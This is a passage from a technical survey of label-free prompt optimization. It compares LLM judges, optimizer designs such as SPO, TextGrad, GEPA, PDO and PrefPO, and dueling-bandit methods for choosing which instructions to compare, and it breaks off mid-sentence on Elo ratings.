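| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.2 | 68.2 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of these judges, never gave the best result. A second experiment varied the optimizer, and the highest score was again 97.8, this time with GPT-4o-mini in all three roles. By contrast, PDO found better instructions with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge than with Llama 3.3.

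Task difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.3 on the navigation puzzle before optimization, which left little room for improvement. It probably also recognizes most wrong answers there, so a stronger judge would help little. PDO's clearest gain came on Geometric, where Llama's accuracy was close to chance.

Chance could account for the rest. The two SPO experiments both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as optimizer with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but their results differ. With Claude 3 Haiku as the task model, one gives 82.0 and the other 89.7. Whether this is a reporting error or ordinary variation between runs, differences of a few points in the table can't establish which judge is best. The puzzle's written requirements may also have mattered, because they left out correctness and a stronger judge may have followed them more closely.

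Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of the judge from that of the optimizer. They used 148 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as a word limit, and counted how many final prompts passed the checks in all 20 attempts. With GPT-4o as both judge and optimizer, 68.2% did. Upgrading only the judge to GPT-5 raised this to 74.3%, while upgrading only the optimizer raised it to 79.7%. With GPT-5 in both roles, the figure was 83.8%. They advise anyone with a limited budget to spend it on the optimizer.

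That advice may not carry over to a loop such as SPO. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, the judge only guided the search, and the software checks picked the final prompt. A bad verdict therefore wasted a round but could not cause a bad prompt to be picked. The judge's accuracy should matter more where it also decides which instruction to keep.

It is reasonable to test the cheaper judge on labelled pairs first and pay for a stronger one only if it fails. The stronger judge adds cost only during optimization. More reasoning is not always necessary. When Singhal and colleagues lowered GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to medium on two tasks, label-free accuracy changed from 0.749 to 0.739 and from 0.764 to 0.753, both well within the variation between runs.

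### Lenient and strict judges

Two judges can rank outputs similarly and still differ in how harshly they grade and what they criticize. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* tested how these differences affect the optimized instruction, using a version of the critique-based ProTeGi on LEXam, a set of open questions from Swiss law exams. Each of four task models optimized its own instruction for six rounds, once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored the answers each model gave to the test questions under both instructions.

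| Task model | Strict judge: original | Strict judge: tuned on strict | Strict judge: tuned on lenient | Lenient judge: original | Lenient judge: tuned on strict | Lenient judge: tuned on lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
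| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

For all four task models, instructions tuned on the lenient judge transferred better to the strict judge than the reverse. The contrast is largest for Qwen3-235B, which gained 12.06 points going from lenient to strict and 5.77 going from strict to lenient. These gains exaggerate the difference because the strict judge's scores started lower. The final scores are almost equal, at 68.67 and 68.77.

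Comparing instructions under the same judge is fairer. Even when the strict judge scored them, the instruction tuned on the lenient judge did better for three of the four task models.

The instructions suggest a reason. The strict judge mostly criticized content that answers should have left out, and the optimizer responded with prohibitions, some tied to particular cases. One instruction warned against straying from a named article of the criminal code to two others. The lenient judge mostly criticized omissions, which led to general advice on structure, such as identifying the type of question before choosing how to answer it. General advice of this kind is more likely to help on new questions.

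The experiment can't isolate the effect of leniency because it had only two judges, which also differ in size and family. The lenient judge belongs to the same family as two of the task models and is identical to one of them. All the optimization runs used a single random seed, and the reported margins of error cover variation from the choice of test questions but not variation between runs.

The researchers also did no systematic human scoring. They read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible. The improved answers were also all longer than the originals. If both judges favor longer answers, an instruction that produces them will transfer from one judge to the other whether or not the answers get the law right.

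These results don't justify choosing a judge because it is lenient. The judge in Wahi's code-quality study was lenient because it failed to penalize serious faults, so a loop that relied on it would not reward removing them. The more useful lesson is that asking the judge what is missing, as well as what is wrong, may keep the optimizer from accumulating narrow prohibitions.

### Checking the result with another judge

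A second judge can show whether an improvement depends on the model that guided the search. Wu and colleagues had four other models rescore the same stored web-search outputs against reference answers, and PDO kept its lead over SPO with all four. The lead was largest with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and smallest with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If PDO had found phrasing that only Llama scores highly, the lead should have disappeared under the other models.

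The check could miss biases that the evaluators share. If all five favor confident or long answers, they will all reward an instruction that produces them. Reference answers limit this by giving each evaluator something to check the facts against, but style can still sway an evaluator when two answers are both broadly correct.

The design has two further gaps. First, both methods optimized against a Llama judge, so the comparison can show which did better but not how much of either method's improvement was real. Measuring that would require also rescoring the outputs of the original, unoptimized instruction. Second, the ten instructions per method were a random sample of those each method produced. Testing a final winner would be more demanding, because the loop selected it for its high judge reward and any exploitation of the judge should be strongest there.

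Ten graduate students compared PDO and SPO outputs without knowing which was which, and on average 87% agreed with Llama about which was better. This is some evidence that people share Llama's preferences, which checks with other models can't provide. But the comparison used only 20 examples, all chosen because Llama had given the two outputs different scores, so it doesn't measure how often Llama gave equal scores to outputs that people would have told apart.

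A team can easily run a stronger version of this check by generating outputs for held-out inputs with both the original and final instructions, then having people and a judge from another model family compare them blind. If the second judge rates the final instruction's outputs higher and the people don't, the two judges probably share a bias.

### Optimizing against several judges

Several judges can also take part in the loop itself. Write judge $k$'s error in favor of a candidate as $e_k = c + d_k$, where $c$ is a bias common to all the judges and $d_k$ is particular to judge $k$. Averaging over $K$ judges gives

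$$\bar{e} = c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k$$

If the individual errors are independent and centered on zero, their average shrinks as judges are added, but the common bias $c$ stays the same. Judges from different model families should therefore help more than several copies of one model, but adding more of them will not remove a bias toward longer outputs that they all share.

How the loop combines the judges' scores matters as much as the number of judges. In one of its LEXam runs, *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* tuned the prompt against an ensemble that counts only the lowest score any judge gives. With Qwen3-32B as the task model, the ensemble score rose by just 0.79 points. When each judge scored the resulting instruction separately, it gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one. Tuning on either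 judge alone had produced higher scores from both.

The researchers blame conflicting feedback, since one judge penalized what the other encouraged. Taking the minimum of the scores may have added to the difficulty. If two judges give an answer 0.4 and 0.7, a change that raises the second score to 0.9 leaves the minimum at 0.4, so the loop registers no progress. A minimum guards against answers that one judge finds seriously flawed, but as the only reward it discards much of the information the judges provide. An average uses every score, though one judge's high score can outweigh another's low one.

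Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization*, present GMPO, a method that combines judges without asking them for verdicts. GMPO first estimates which parts of a prompt matter most. It treats the presence of each part as a continuous variable and uses a gradient to approximate how removing that part would affect the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass through a model, whereas testing each part separately would take longer for longer prompts. A generator then proposes edits, and several small judge models select among them by cross-entropy loss, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model.

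Zhao and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics, reasoning, instruction-following and safety benchmarks at much lower cost. They present the use of several judges as a way to avoid overfitting to one evaluator, since such overfitting weakens transfer to other models and domains. Unlike SPO or PDO, the approach must be supplied with a target text for its cross-entropy loss to score. Its backward pass also requires access to a model's internal computations, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface.

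There is little direct evidence that adding judges to a loop that relies on written verdicts improves the final instruction. A team with two good judges may get more from using one in the loop and keeping the other to check the result. If the loop's judge rates the final instruction above the original on 70% of held-out inputs and the other judge does so on only 52%, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the loop's judge.

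## How the optimizer writes new instructions

A judge can only choose among the instructions that the optimizer writes. Methods differ mainly in what the optimizer receives before it writes a new instruction, which ranges from the current instruction alone to a full record of what the task model did with it.

| Method | What the optimizer receives | Request, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | The incumbent and its outputs | Find the weaknesses in these outputs and write a better instruction |
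| OPRO | Earlier instructions with their scores, and a few solved examples | Write a new instruction that differs from these and scores higher |
| ProTeGi | The current instruction and examples it got wrong | Explain why the instruction led to these errors, then fix it |
| TextGrad | The current instruction, its outputs and critiques of them | Explain how the instruction should change to improve the outputs, then change it |
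| GEPA | The current instruction, a record of the run, scores and written feedback | Trace successes and failures to parts of the instruction, then revise it |
| PDO | The instruction currently in the lead | Write a variation |
| PrefPO | The losing instruction and the judge's feedback | Fix these faults and keep the task the same |

### What can go wrong with each method

SPO's optimizer has to find weaknesses without being told which outputs are wrong. It may use general knowledge instead, as it did in Mistral's job-title example.

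OPRO, the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the optimizer scores instead of explanations. At each step, the prompt lists the 20 best instructions so far, from the lowest score to the highest, and requests eight new ones. Listing the best instructions last worked better than the reverse order or a random one. But small changes in wording can cause large changes in score, so the optimizer can easily find a false pattern in the list. On grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 71.8 with "Let's think step by step", 60.5 with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4 with a sentence that combined the two. Newer models are probably less sensitive to phrases like these.

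OPRO also needs scores that are comparable across rounds. Win rates against the current best instruction aren't comparable once that instruction changes, so a label-free version would have to compare every instruction's outputs with the same reference outputs.

ProTeGi and similar methods start from the current prompt's failures. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces the template of one such method, PE2, which lists wrong predictions beside the right answers and includes a question about why the prompt could have caused the errors. Without labels, the judge has to find the failures. If it flags a correct output, the optimizer will try to fix something that already works.

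*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supplies the most evidence, recording the system's reasoning and tool calls on a few inputs. It adds any text the evaluation produces, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed rubric items. In a label-free loop, a judge's critique could replace that text. A revised instruction joins the pool of candidates if it scores higher on the same inputs.

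To choose which instruction to rewrite, GEPA first finds the highest-scoring instructions in the pool for each validation input. It removes any instruction that another one dominates, then randomly draws one of the rest, favoring those that lead on more inputs. An instruction with a mediocre average can therefore remain a candidate by solving one hard input. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. The score reached only 54.9 when the method always rewrote the top instruction, and about 54 when it kept the best four.

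Those scores came from labels. If a judge graded outputs from 1 to 5 instead, many instructions would tie for the top grade on each input, and one overly generous grade could keep a poor instruction in the pool. GEPA's instructions can also contain details specific to particular inputs. One instruction for writing search queries included an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011.

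PDO writes variations of the instruction that leads its head-to-head comparisons. Singhal and colleagues point out that PDO writes these without feedback on performance, so they can easily inherit the leader's faults. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three reasoning benchmarks to test rewriting without feedback. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning did not significantly improve performance. Asking a model to improve the instruction helped on two benchmarks, but rewriting with feedback on the outputs did better than that on two of the three.

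### PrefPO edits the loser

PrefPO combines the judge's comparison with a critique. One run works as follows.

1. Start with a pool of two instructions. If there is only one, have a model write a clearer version of it.
2. Draw two instructions at random and run the task model with each.
3. Give the judge both sets of outputs and the written criteria. It returns its preference and explains what the losing outputs lack.
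4. Give the optimizer the losing instruction and this feedback, and ask for an improved version.
5. Add the new version to the pool, and keep both of the instructions just compared.
6. After 15 rounds, choose the final instruction from the pool.

Editing the instruction that lost a comparison can produce one better than the winner. Suppose one instruction produces ticket summaries that include the error code, while another produces clearer summaries that omit it. The judge picks the first, and its feedback identifies the omission. The optimizer then adds a request for the error code to the second instruction, and the new version may beat both originals.

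One drawback is that the optimizer never receives the text of the winning instruction, so it can't reuse a sentence that works. Random drawing also becomes less efficient as the pool grows. By the fifteenth round the pool holds 16 instructions, and each has a one-in-eight chance of being in the next comparison.

Singhal and colleagues add the optimizer's request to the end of the judge's conversation, so the optimizer receives the outputs and the criteria as well as the judge's feedback. With OpenAI's reasoning models, this also gives the optimizer access to the judge's hidden reasoning.

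### Upgrading the optimizer or the judge

In the upgrade experiment described earlier, a stronger optimizer raised PrefPO's pass rate by 11.5 percentage points and a stronger judge raised it by 6.1. The shared conversation makes these results harder to interpret. An optimizer that can read the outputs may notice faults that the judge missed, so upgrading the optimizer can also improve the diagnosis.

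The two upgrades also differ by only about eight prompts out of 148. Singhal and colleagues give 95% margins of about six points on similar pass rates, so the ranking could change in another run.

Another of their experiments suggests that the judge is the limiting factor. On the pronoun task, with GPT-5 as both judge and optimizer and 50 labelled examples, 89% of rewrites beat the instruction they started from, and the average gain was 10.7 points. Without labels, only 32% to 47% of rewrites were improvements. The optimizer also saw the labels, through the shared conversation, so the experiment can't fully separate the judge's effect from the optimizer's. It does show that a strong optimizer can make instructions worse when it has no reliable information about which answers are wrong.

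On prompts with explicit requirements, the judge was right 82% of the time, and 84% of the rewrites made without labels were improvements. A better optimizer is therefore worth paying for once the judge can recognize good outputs. If the judge is barely more accurate than chance, the money is better spent on improving the judge or getting some labels.

### Whether a critique works like a gradient

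TextGrad imitates the calculation of a gradient with three requests to a model. The first asks how an output $y$ should change to get a better evaluation $L$. The second asks how the instruction $p$ should change to produce such an output. The third asks for the new instruction. The second request imitates the chain rule, which calculates the effect of $p$ on $L$ by way of $y$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial p}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

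None of these requests computes a derivative, so the analogy has to be tested by experiment. Melcer and colleagues tested it on graduate-level science questions, a harder version of the Web of Lies puzzle, and arithmetic with invented operators. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, and most runs had ten rounds of three questions each.

| Test | What the analogy predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
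| Replace the three requests with one | Worse instructions | Worse on Web of Lies when the loop accepted every rewrite; no other significant difference |
| Present wrong answers as correct ones | Much worse instructions | No significant drop |
| Run 100 rounds on the same 30 questions | Overfitting to those questions | Little change after the first ten rounds |
| Run 100 rounds with wrong answers | The task model learns to give them | It did not |

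Their explanation is that optimization mostly adds general advice, such as to follow the answer format, reason step by step, or not give up early. It rarely adds anything specific to one question, so a wrong answer to any one question does little harm.

Leaving out the answers, which is closer to what SPO does, significantly lowered accuracy on Web of Lies when the loop accepted every rewrite, but not on the other two benchmarks. Leaving them out was worse than giving the optimizer wrong ones, possibly because the task model often wrongly answered "unknown" and even a random answer usually contradicted that, so the optimizer still learned to discourage it.

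A critique can also help for the wrong reason. In one run on Web of Lies, a model acting as critic stated that a puzzle had a definite answer when part of it was impossible to determine. The optimizer wrote a rule from this, saying that such puzzles always have definite answers and that the task model should never accept "unknown" prematurely. The rule was false, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer. When the optimizer received the correct answers, it usually wrote milder and more accurate advice, which the task model often failed to follow fully.

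A higher score doesn't mean the new rules are true. In a system for sorting job applicants or support tickets, a rule against answering "unknown" could hide the cases that a person should review.

These experiments used only one model, their results varied widely between runs, and the tests that selected among candidates had only five runs per setting. Based on these results, wrong answers are unlikely to have a large effect, but they could have a small one.

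The analogy can also mislead when two critiques differ. *MAPGD* (2025) gives an example in which one critique is that the labels "Yes" and "No" need a clearer definition, and another is that the examples need more variety. Their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two texts match in meaning, is 0.13. *MAPGD* treats this as strong disagreement that would lead to incompatible edits. But a value near zero means the critiques are unrelated, not opposed, and a single prompt could easily define its labels clearly and include more varied examples.

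### How much to put into one critique

Giving the optimizer more examples helps only up to a point. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) ran TextGrad on algebra problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the task model and GPT-4o as the optimizer. When every critique covered the whole training set, accuracy peaked at about 50 examples and then fell, even though up to 110 fit in the context. Taking small batches from a set of 300 examples worked slightly better, with accuracy just over half a point above the best result from a single large batch.

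With batches of five examples, accuracy swung widely from one step to the next. Batches of ten were slightly steadier, but the gains disappeared with much larger batches. The comparison used a single random seed, and newer models handle long contexts better, so these numbers are only a starting point.

Critiques are vaguer when they cover several criteria at once. In the main runs of *When Gradients Collide*, which used Qwen3 models, critiques that jointly covered the fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency of summaries scored 3.7 out of 10 for specificity, while critiques of one criterion scored 9.0. The optimizer followed vague critiques almost as closely as specific ones, so it did not correct for the vagueness.

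Instructions written from separate critiques can still interfere with each other when combined in one prompt. The study put the best instruction found for each of the four criteria into a single prompt. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.220, compared with 0.305 when each criterion had its own prompt and 0.284 for the generic starting prompt.

The proposed cause is uneven length. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four, so the longer text may have drawn attention away from the shorter. The scores only partly support this explanation. Correlation for consistency fell from 0.363 to 0.105, but correlation for relevance rose from 0.168 to 0.257 despite its short instruction.

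The case against combining criteria is also less clear in a rerun with DeepSeek models. Prompts for one criterion improved the most, from 0.287 to 0.403, but prompts for all four started higher and finished between 0.409 and 0.429. Each setting had only three runs, and all of them used human ratings to write the critiques. For a loop without labels, a sensible compromise is to ask the judge for a separate comment on each criterion, then have the optimizer fix only the most serious fault in each round.

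### Prompts that keep growing

Each critique tends to add a rule, and optimizers seldom remove one. Singhal and colleagues measured this growth on the 148 prompts with explicit requirements. In the table, repetition is the increase in the share of repeated three-word sequences, and the pass rate is the share of prompts that passed all 20 attempts.

| Method | Length relative to the original | Increase in repetition | Pass rate |
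|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 0.117 | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 0.044 | 82.4% |
| PrefPO with minimal edits | 2.2 times | 0.012 | 75.7% |

One of the original prompts asked for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, ending with a set phrase. TextGrad's version of the prompt was 4,002 characters long, and PrefPO's was 350. TextGrad's version banned apostrophes, accented letters and blank lines at the start or end, and it required the model to check the character code of the final question mark. Both versions passed every attempt, so the extra rules didn't raise the pass rate, and they ruled out many acceptable poems.

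PrefPO's method of choosing what to edit probably explains part of the difference. TextGrad edits the same prompt 15 times in a row. PrefPO spreads its 15 edits across a pool. If each instruction in the pool is equally likely to lose, the expected number of successive edits behind the newest one is

$$1 + \sum_{n=3}^{16}\frac{1}{n} \approx 2.9$$

The average lengths cover all the prompts each method produced, not only the final ones, so PrefPO's average also includes many lightly edited prompts.

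The minimal-edit variant adds one line to the optimizer's request, asking for minimal changes and no ad hoc additions. About ten fewer of the 148 prompts pass with this variant than with standard PrefPO. Part of this gap may be because the variant improves more slowly. After ten rounds, standard PrefPO had already reached its final pass rate of 82%, while the minimal-edit variant was at 72% and still improving.

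Agrawal and colleagues found that higher-scoring optimizers tended to produce shorter prompts. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, which scored lower. That comparison favors GEPA on length, though, because MIPROv2 adds worked examples to its prompts.

### Practical settings for the optimizer

It is reasonable to allow full rewrites for the first few rounds, then ask for minimal edits. None of these studies tested that combination, but it would allow large changes when there is most to gain and limit how much the instructions grow afterwards. The request should also let the optimizer delete or replace rules, since a request that only lists faults encourages additions. Text that other software depends on, such as the answer format, should stay fixed. A length limit also helps, though a two-sentence starting instruction may need to grow several times longer.

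Requesting several candidates per round can also help. In a follow-up on the Web of Lies task, Melcer and colleagues compared loops that tested candidates on labelled questions with one that accepted every rewrite. Testing five candidates per round gave significantly better results than accepting every rewrite, but testing one did not. Choosing among the five would be less reliable with a judge than with labels.

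For memory, adding a long history to the optimizer's context works less well than choosing carefully which earlier instruction to rewrite. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* found no steady benefit from pasting in more past prompts, and going from five to twelve seemed to reduce accuracy. Its alternative draws earlier prompts at random, favoring those with higher scores. In general form, the chance of drawing prompt $i$ with score $s_i$ is

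$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favors high scores more strongly. With two prompts that score 0.9 and 0.8, the better one has a 52% chance if $\beta = 1$ and an 88% chance if $\beta = 20$. The full method draws five prompts, tests them on a fresh batch and rewrites the best. It raised TextGrad's accuracy on algebra from 84.7% to 86.8%, using labels for the scores. A label-free loop could use win rates against fixed reference outputs instead. It is also worth keeping a short list of rejected changes, so that the optimizer doesn't propose them again.

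The optimizer needs the written requirements, some outputs and a critique, but it should not receive the held-out inputs. The judge's prompt, reasoning and model name are also worth hiding, since they can all help the optimizer tailor its instructions to that particular judge. SPO hides the critique as well, so the optimizer has to guess why a candidate lost. PrefPO instead passes on the judge's whole conversation.

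A compromise is to give the optimizer only a short critique in general terms. PrefPO's judge prompt for the reasoning tasks already calls for feedback that doesn't depend on a specific question. "The summaries omit error codes" is more useful to the optimizer than "the third summary omits code 504", and less likely to produce a rule that fits only one ticket. Singhal and colleagues did not test PrefPO without the shared conversation, so a team that hides it should check how many rewrites still improve on their starting instruction.

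## Deciding which instructions to compare

A loop that keeps several instructions has to find the best one with a limited number of judge calls. The most thorough way is to compare every pair. For $K$ instructions and $n$ inputs, this takes

$$n \cdot \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

judge calls. The cost grows with $nK^2$, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples it. Twenty instructions form 190 pairs, and comparing each pair on 25 inputs takes 4,750 judge calls. The task model needs only 500 runs if the loop stores its outputs, since each instruction has to process each input only once.

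SPO avoids this by comparing each candidate only with the incumbent, but it never returns to a discarded instruction. If the judge picks the worse of the two, the better one is lost, whether it was the candidate or the incumbent. Keeping a pool of instructions lets later comparisons correct an early mistake, but the loop then needs a rule for choosing the next pair.

### Duels between instructions

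Statisticians study a similar problem called the multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must divide plays between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In a *dueling bandit*, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which one did better. Wu and colleagues treat each instruction as a machine and each verdict on one input as a duel.

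Let $\mu(i,j)$ be the probability that the judge prefers instruction $i$'s output to instruction $j$'s on a random input. Instruction $i$ beats $j$ if $\mu(i,j) > 1/2$. An instruction that beats all the others is a *Condorcet winner*.

There may be no Condorcet winner, even with a perfect judge. Suppose that a third of support tickets concern billing, a third faults and a third deliveries. The summaries rank, best first, A, B, C on billing, B, C, A on faults, and C, A, B on deliveries. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of tickets. A loop with a single incumbent could start with A, replace it with C, and then replace C with B, without ever comparing B with A, which beats it.

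PDO therefore looks for the Copeland winner, the instruction that beats the most others. The Copeland score is

$$C(i) = \left|\{\, j \neq i : \mu(i,j) > \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}\right|$$

The next table gives made-up results for four instructions after 25 duels between each pair. Each row shows how often that instruction won.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Copeland score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
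| A | – | 14 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 0.560 |
| B | 11 | – | 16 | 17 | 2 | 0.587 |
| C | 15 | 9 | – | 12 | 1 | 0.480 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 13 | – | 1 | 0.373 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner. A and B tie with a Copeland score of 2. PDO breaks ties by average win rate, which favors B, even though A won their direct duels 14 to 11.

Those 14 wins are weak evidence. If every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after 14 wins and 11 losses A's true win rate against B follows a Beta(15, 12) distribution. Its mean is 0.56, and the probability that the rate is above one half is 0.72. With the same share of wins in 250 duels, that probability would be 0.97. Even then, it would only be the probability that the judge prefers A, and the judge's preference may not match A's true quality.

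The cycle is also uncertain, since the same calculation gives a probability of only about 0.55 that all three of its results identify the better instruction. The Copeland score is also sensitive to close results. If C had won one more duel against D, it would have tied with A and B.

A Copeland score counts a narrow win as much as a large one. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) describe an extreme case in which one option beats each of the others 50.1% of the time, while a second loses to the first by that margin but beats all the rest every time. The first is the Condorcet winner, though Wu and Liu note that the Borda criterion, which ranks options by average win rate, may suit such a case better. With prompts, a slight bias in the judge could easily account for a 50.1% win rate.

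The weakness of average win rates is that they depend on which other instructions are in the pool. In the table, A does slightly better than B against D. If the optimizer added three near-copies of D with the same results, A's average would overtake B's, even though neither instruction had changed. Removing near-duplicates before ranking a pool is worthwhile, and so is checking whether the two measures agree.

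### Double Thompson Sampling, step by step

PDO chooses its duels by Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu developed for dueling bandits in general. Thompson sampling makes choices by drawing random values that reflect the evidence so far. Options with strong records usually get high values, but options with few results sometimes do too, so the method keeps testing those as well. "Double" refers to the separate draws for the two sides of a duel, called the favorite and the challenger below.

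For each pair of instructions $i$ and $j$, PDO stores $W_{ij}$, the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, and $N_{ij} = W_{ij} + W_{ji}$, the number of duels between them.

1. **Describe the uncertainty.** Model the chance that $i$ beats $j$ as

$$\theta_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}(W_{ij}+1,\; W_{ji}+1)$$

2. **Calculate upper and lower bounds.** At step $t$, these are

$$u_{ij},\, l_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{N_{ij}} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{\max\{1, N_{ij}\}}}$$

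where $\alpha$ sets the width. PDO uses 1.2.

3. **Make a shortlist.** For each instruction, count the opponents that it could still plausibly beat, meaning those with $u_{ij} \geq 0.5$. Keep the instructions with the highest count.
4. **Pick the favorite.** Draw one value of $\theta_{ij}$ for every pair. The favorite is the shortlisted instruction that beats the most opponents according to these draws.
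5. **Pick the challenger.** Leave out any opponent that the favorite has clearly beaten, meaning one with a lower bound above 0.5. For the rest, draw new values for their chance of beating the favorite, and pick the highest.
6. **Hold the duel.** Ask the judge to compare the two outputs, and add the result to the win counts.

For the four instructions in the table, the draws in step 4 might give A a 0.47 chance of beating B, 0.38 of beating C and 0.74 of beating D. B gets 0.66 against C and 0.71 against D, and C gets 0.55 against D. B has a better than even chance against all three opponents in these draws, so it is the favorite, even though it lost to A in the table. In step 5, the new draws give A a 0.58 chance of beating B, C 0.41 and D 0.33. A has the highest chance, so it is the challenger. The next duel is therefore between A and B, and it is still undecided which of them leads. If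 A wins, the distribution for its win rate against B becomes Beta(16, 12).

The bounds have no effect in this example. After 150 duels in total, with 25 for each pair, the margin on either side of the win rate is 0.49, so only an instruction that had won all 25 duels would count as clearly better. The margin also widens as $t$ grows, and after 750 duels even winning all 25 would not be enough. PDO's pseudocode counts $t$ in rounds of several duels, but the margin is still 0.40 at round 30, so in a run of this size the random draws almost entirely determine which instructions are compared.

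For the same reason, it probably matters little that PDO leaves out challengers that the favorite has clearly beaten, whereas Wu and Liu's original algorithm leaves out those that have clearly beaten the favorite. Their long-run guarantee applies to their own rule, so it doesn't automatically cover PDO's.

In the main experiments, PDO ran for 30 rounds of 25 duels. These 750 judge calls are about a sixth of what comparing every pair of 20 instructions on 25 inputs would take. Read literally, the pseudocode uses a single pair for each round, so the first ten rounds would cover at most ten of the 190 pairs, too few to rank the pool. An implementation should choose a new pair for every duel, or at least after every few.

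### Adding and removing instructions

Choosing duels well only finds the best instruction already in the pool, so PDO also changes the pool during the run. On the reasoning tasks, it starts with 20 instructions, which a model writes using a summary of the dataset, some unlabelled examples and randomly chosen writing tips. At rounds 10 and 20, it takes the three instructions with the highest Copeland scores, writes ten variations of them, and removes the ten lowest-ranked instructions. A variation may have a different tone or wording, or include invented worked examples.

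New instructions start with no wins or losses, so their distribution is Beta(1, 1), which makes every win rate equally likely. Their draws therefore vary widely, and some of these instructions will quickly enter a duel.

The argument for varying the leaders is that similar instructions should perform similarly. Formally, Wu and colleagues assume that quality changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between two instructions:

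$$C(p) \geq C(p_{\text{top}}) - L \cdot d(p, p_{\text{top}})$$

This assumption is doubtful if distance means similarity of wording. In the OPRO experiments described earlier, short phrases with nearly the same meaning had scores that differed by more than ten points. The assumption is probably safer with newer models.

Wu and colleagues compared runs with and without these changes to the pool on 16 reasoning tasks. The changes raised accuracy significantly on eight. The largest increases were on Tracking-7 (0.585 to 0.647), Geometric (0.611 to 0.672), Web of Lies (0.919 to 0.979) and Tracking-5 (0.793 to 0.833). These four tasks account for about four fifths of the total gain. On four others, accuracy fell by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs.

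With 16 tests, roughly one would look significant by chance. Under a strict correction for this, only the gains on Geometric and Web of Lies remain significant. The runs with mutation also tried 40 instructions instead of 20, so the gains may come from having more candidates rather than from varying the leaders. A comparison with 20 additional instructions written from scratch would distinguish between the two explanations.

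### How much the choice of duels matters

Wu and colleagues tried six methods of choosing duels on the web-search questions, each with the same number of judge calls. The table shows each method's score, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged over the four types of question.

| Rule for choosing duels | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.31 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Self-Sparring | 4.30 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
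| RMED | 4.27 | 4.34 | 4.37 |
| RUCB | 4.24 | 4.32 | 4.34 |
| MergeRUCB | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.34 |
| Random | 4.21 | 4.28 | 4.31 |

At round 15, Double Thompson Sampling leads random choice by only 0.10 on average, and by 0.13 on questions that ask for a description (4.61 against 4.48). The reduction in judge calls is more impressive, because Double Thompson Sampling does about as well after five rounds as random choice does after fifteen. Wu and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores, so the order of the closest methods is uncertain.

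Self-Sparring does equally well and is easier to implement. It also relies on random draws, but it keeps one overall win record for each instruction instead of a record for each pair. RUCB and MergeRUCB choose duels from confidence bounds. On questions about entities, random choice did better than RUCB at all three checkpoints. Wu and colleagues suggest that such rules use too much of a short, noisy run on separating near-ties. That is plausible, since halving the gap between two instructions quadruples the number of duels needed to separate them.

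Wu and colleagues also timed PDO against SPO. PDO took 3.1 to 4.4 minutes and SPO took 6.2 to 7.5, but PDO ran for 10 rounds and SPO for 20, so the time per round was similar. They chose 10 rounds because PDO's test score had already passed SPO's by then. A team without labels wouldn't have that score to help it decide when to stop.

PDO can finish sooner than SPO while making more model calls, because it can run many duels at once, whereas SPO has to wait for each verdict before it writes the next candidate. In the reported setup, SPO makes 10 model calls a round, or 200 in all. Ten rounds of PDO with 50 duels each make 500 judge calls, plus the task model's calls. A team paying by the call may therefore find SPO cheaper.

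### Why Elo ratings didn't help PrefPO

PrefPO normally draws its pairs at random. Singhal and colleagues also tested a version that uses Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every instruction starts with a rating of 1500, and each round compares the two with the highest ratings. If their ratings are $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected result for $i$ and its new rating are

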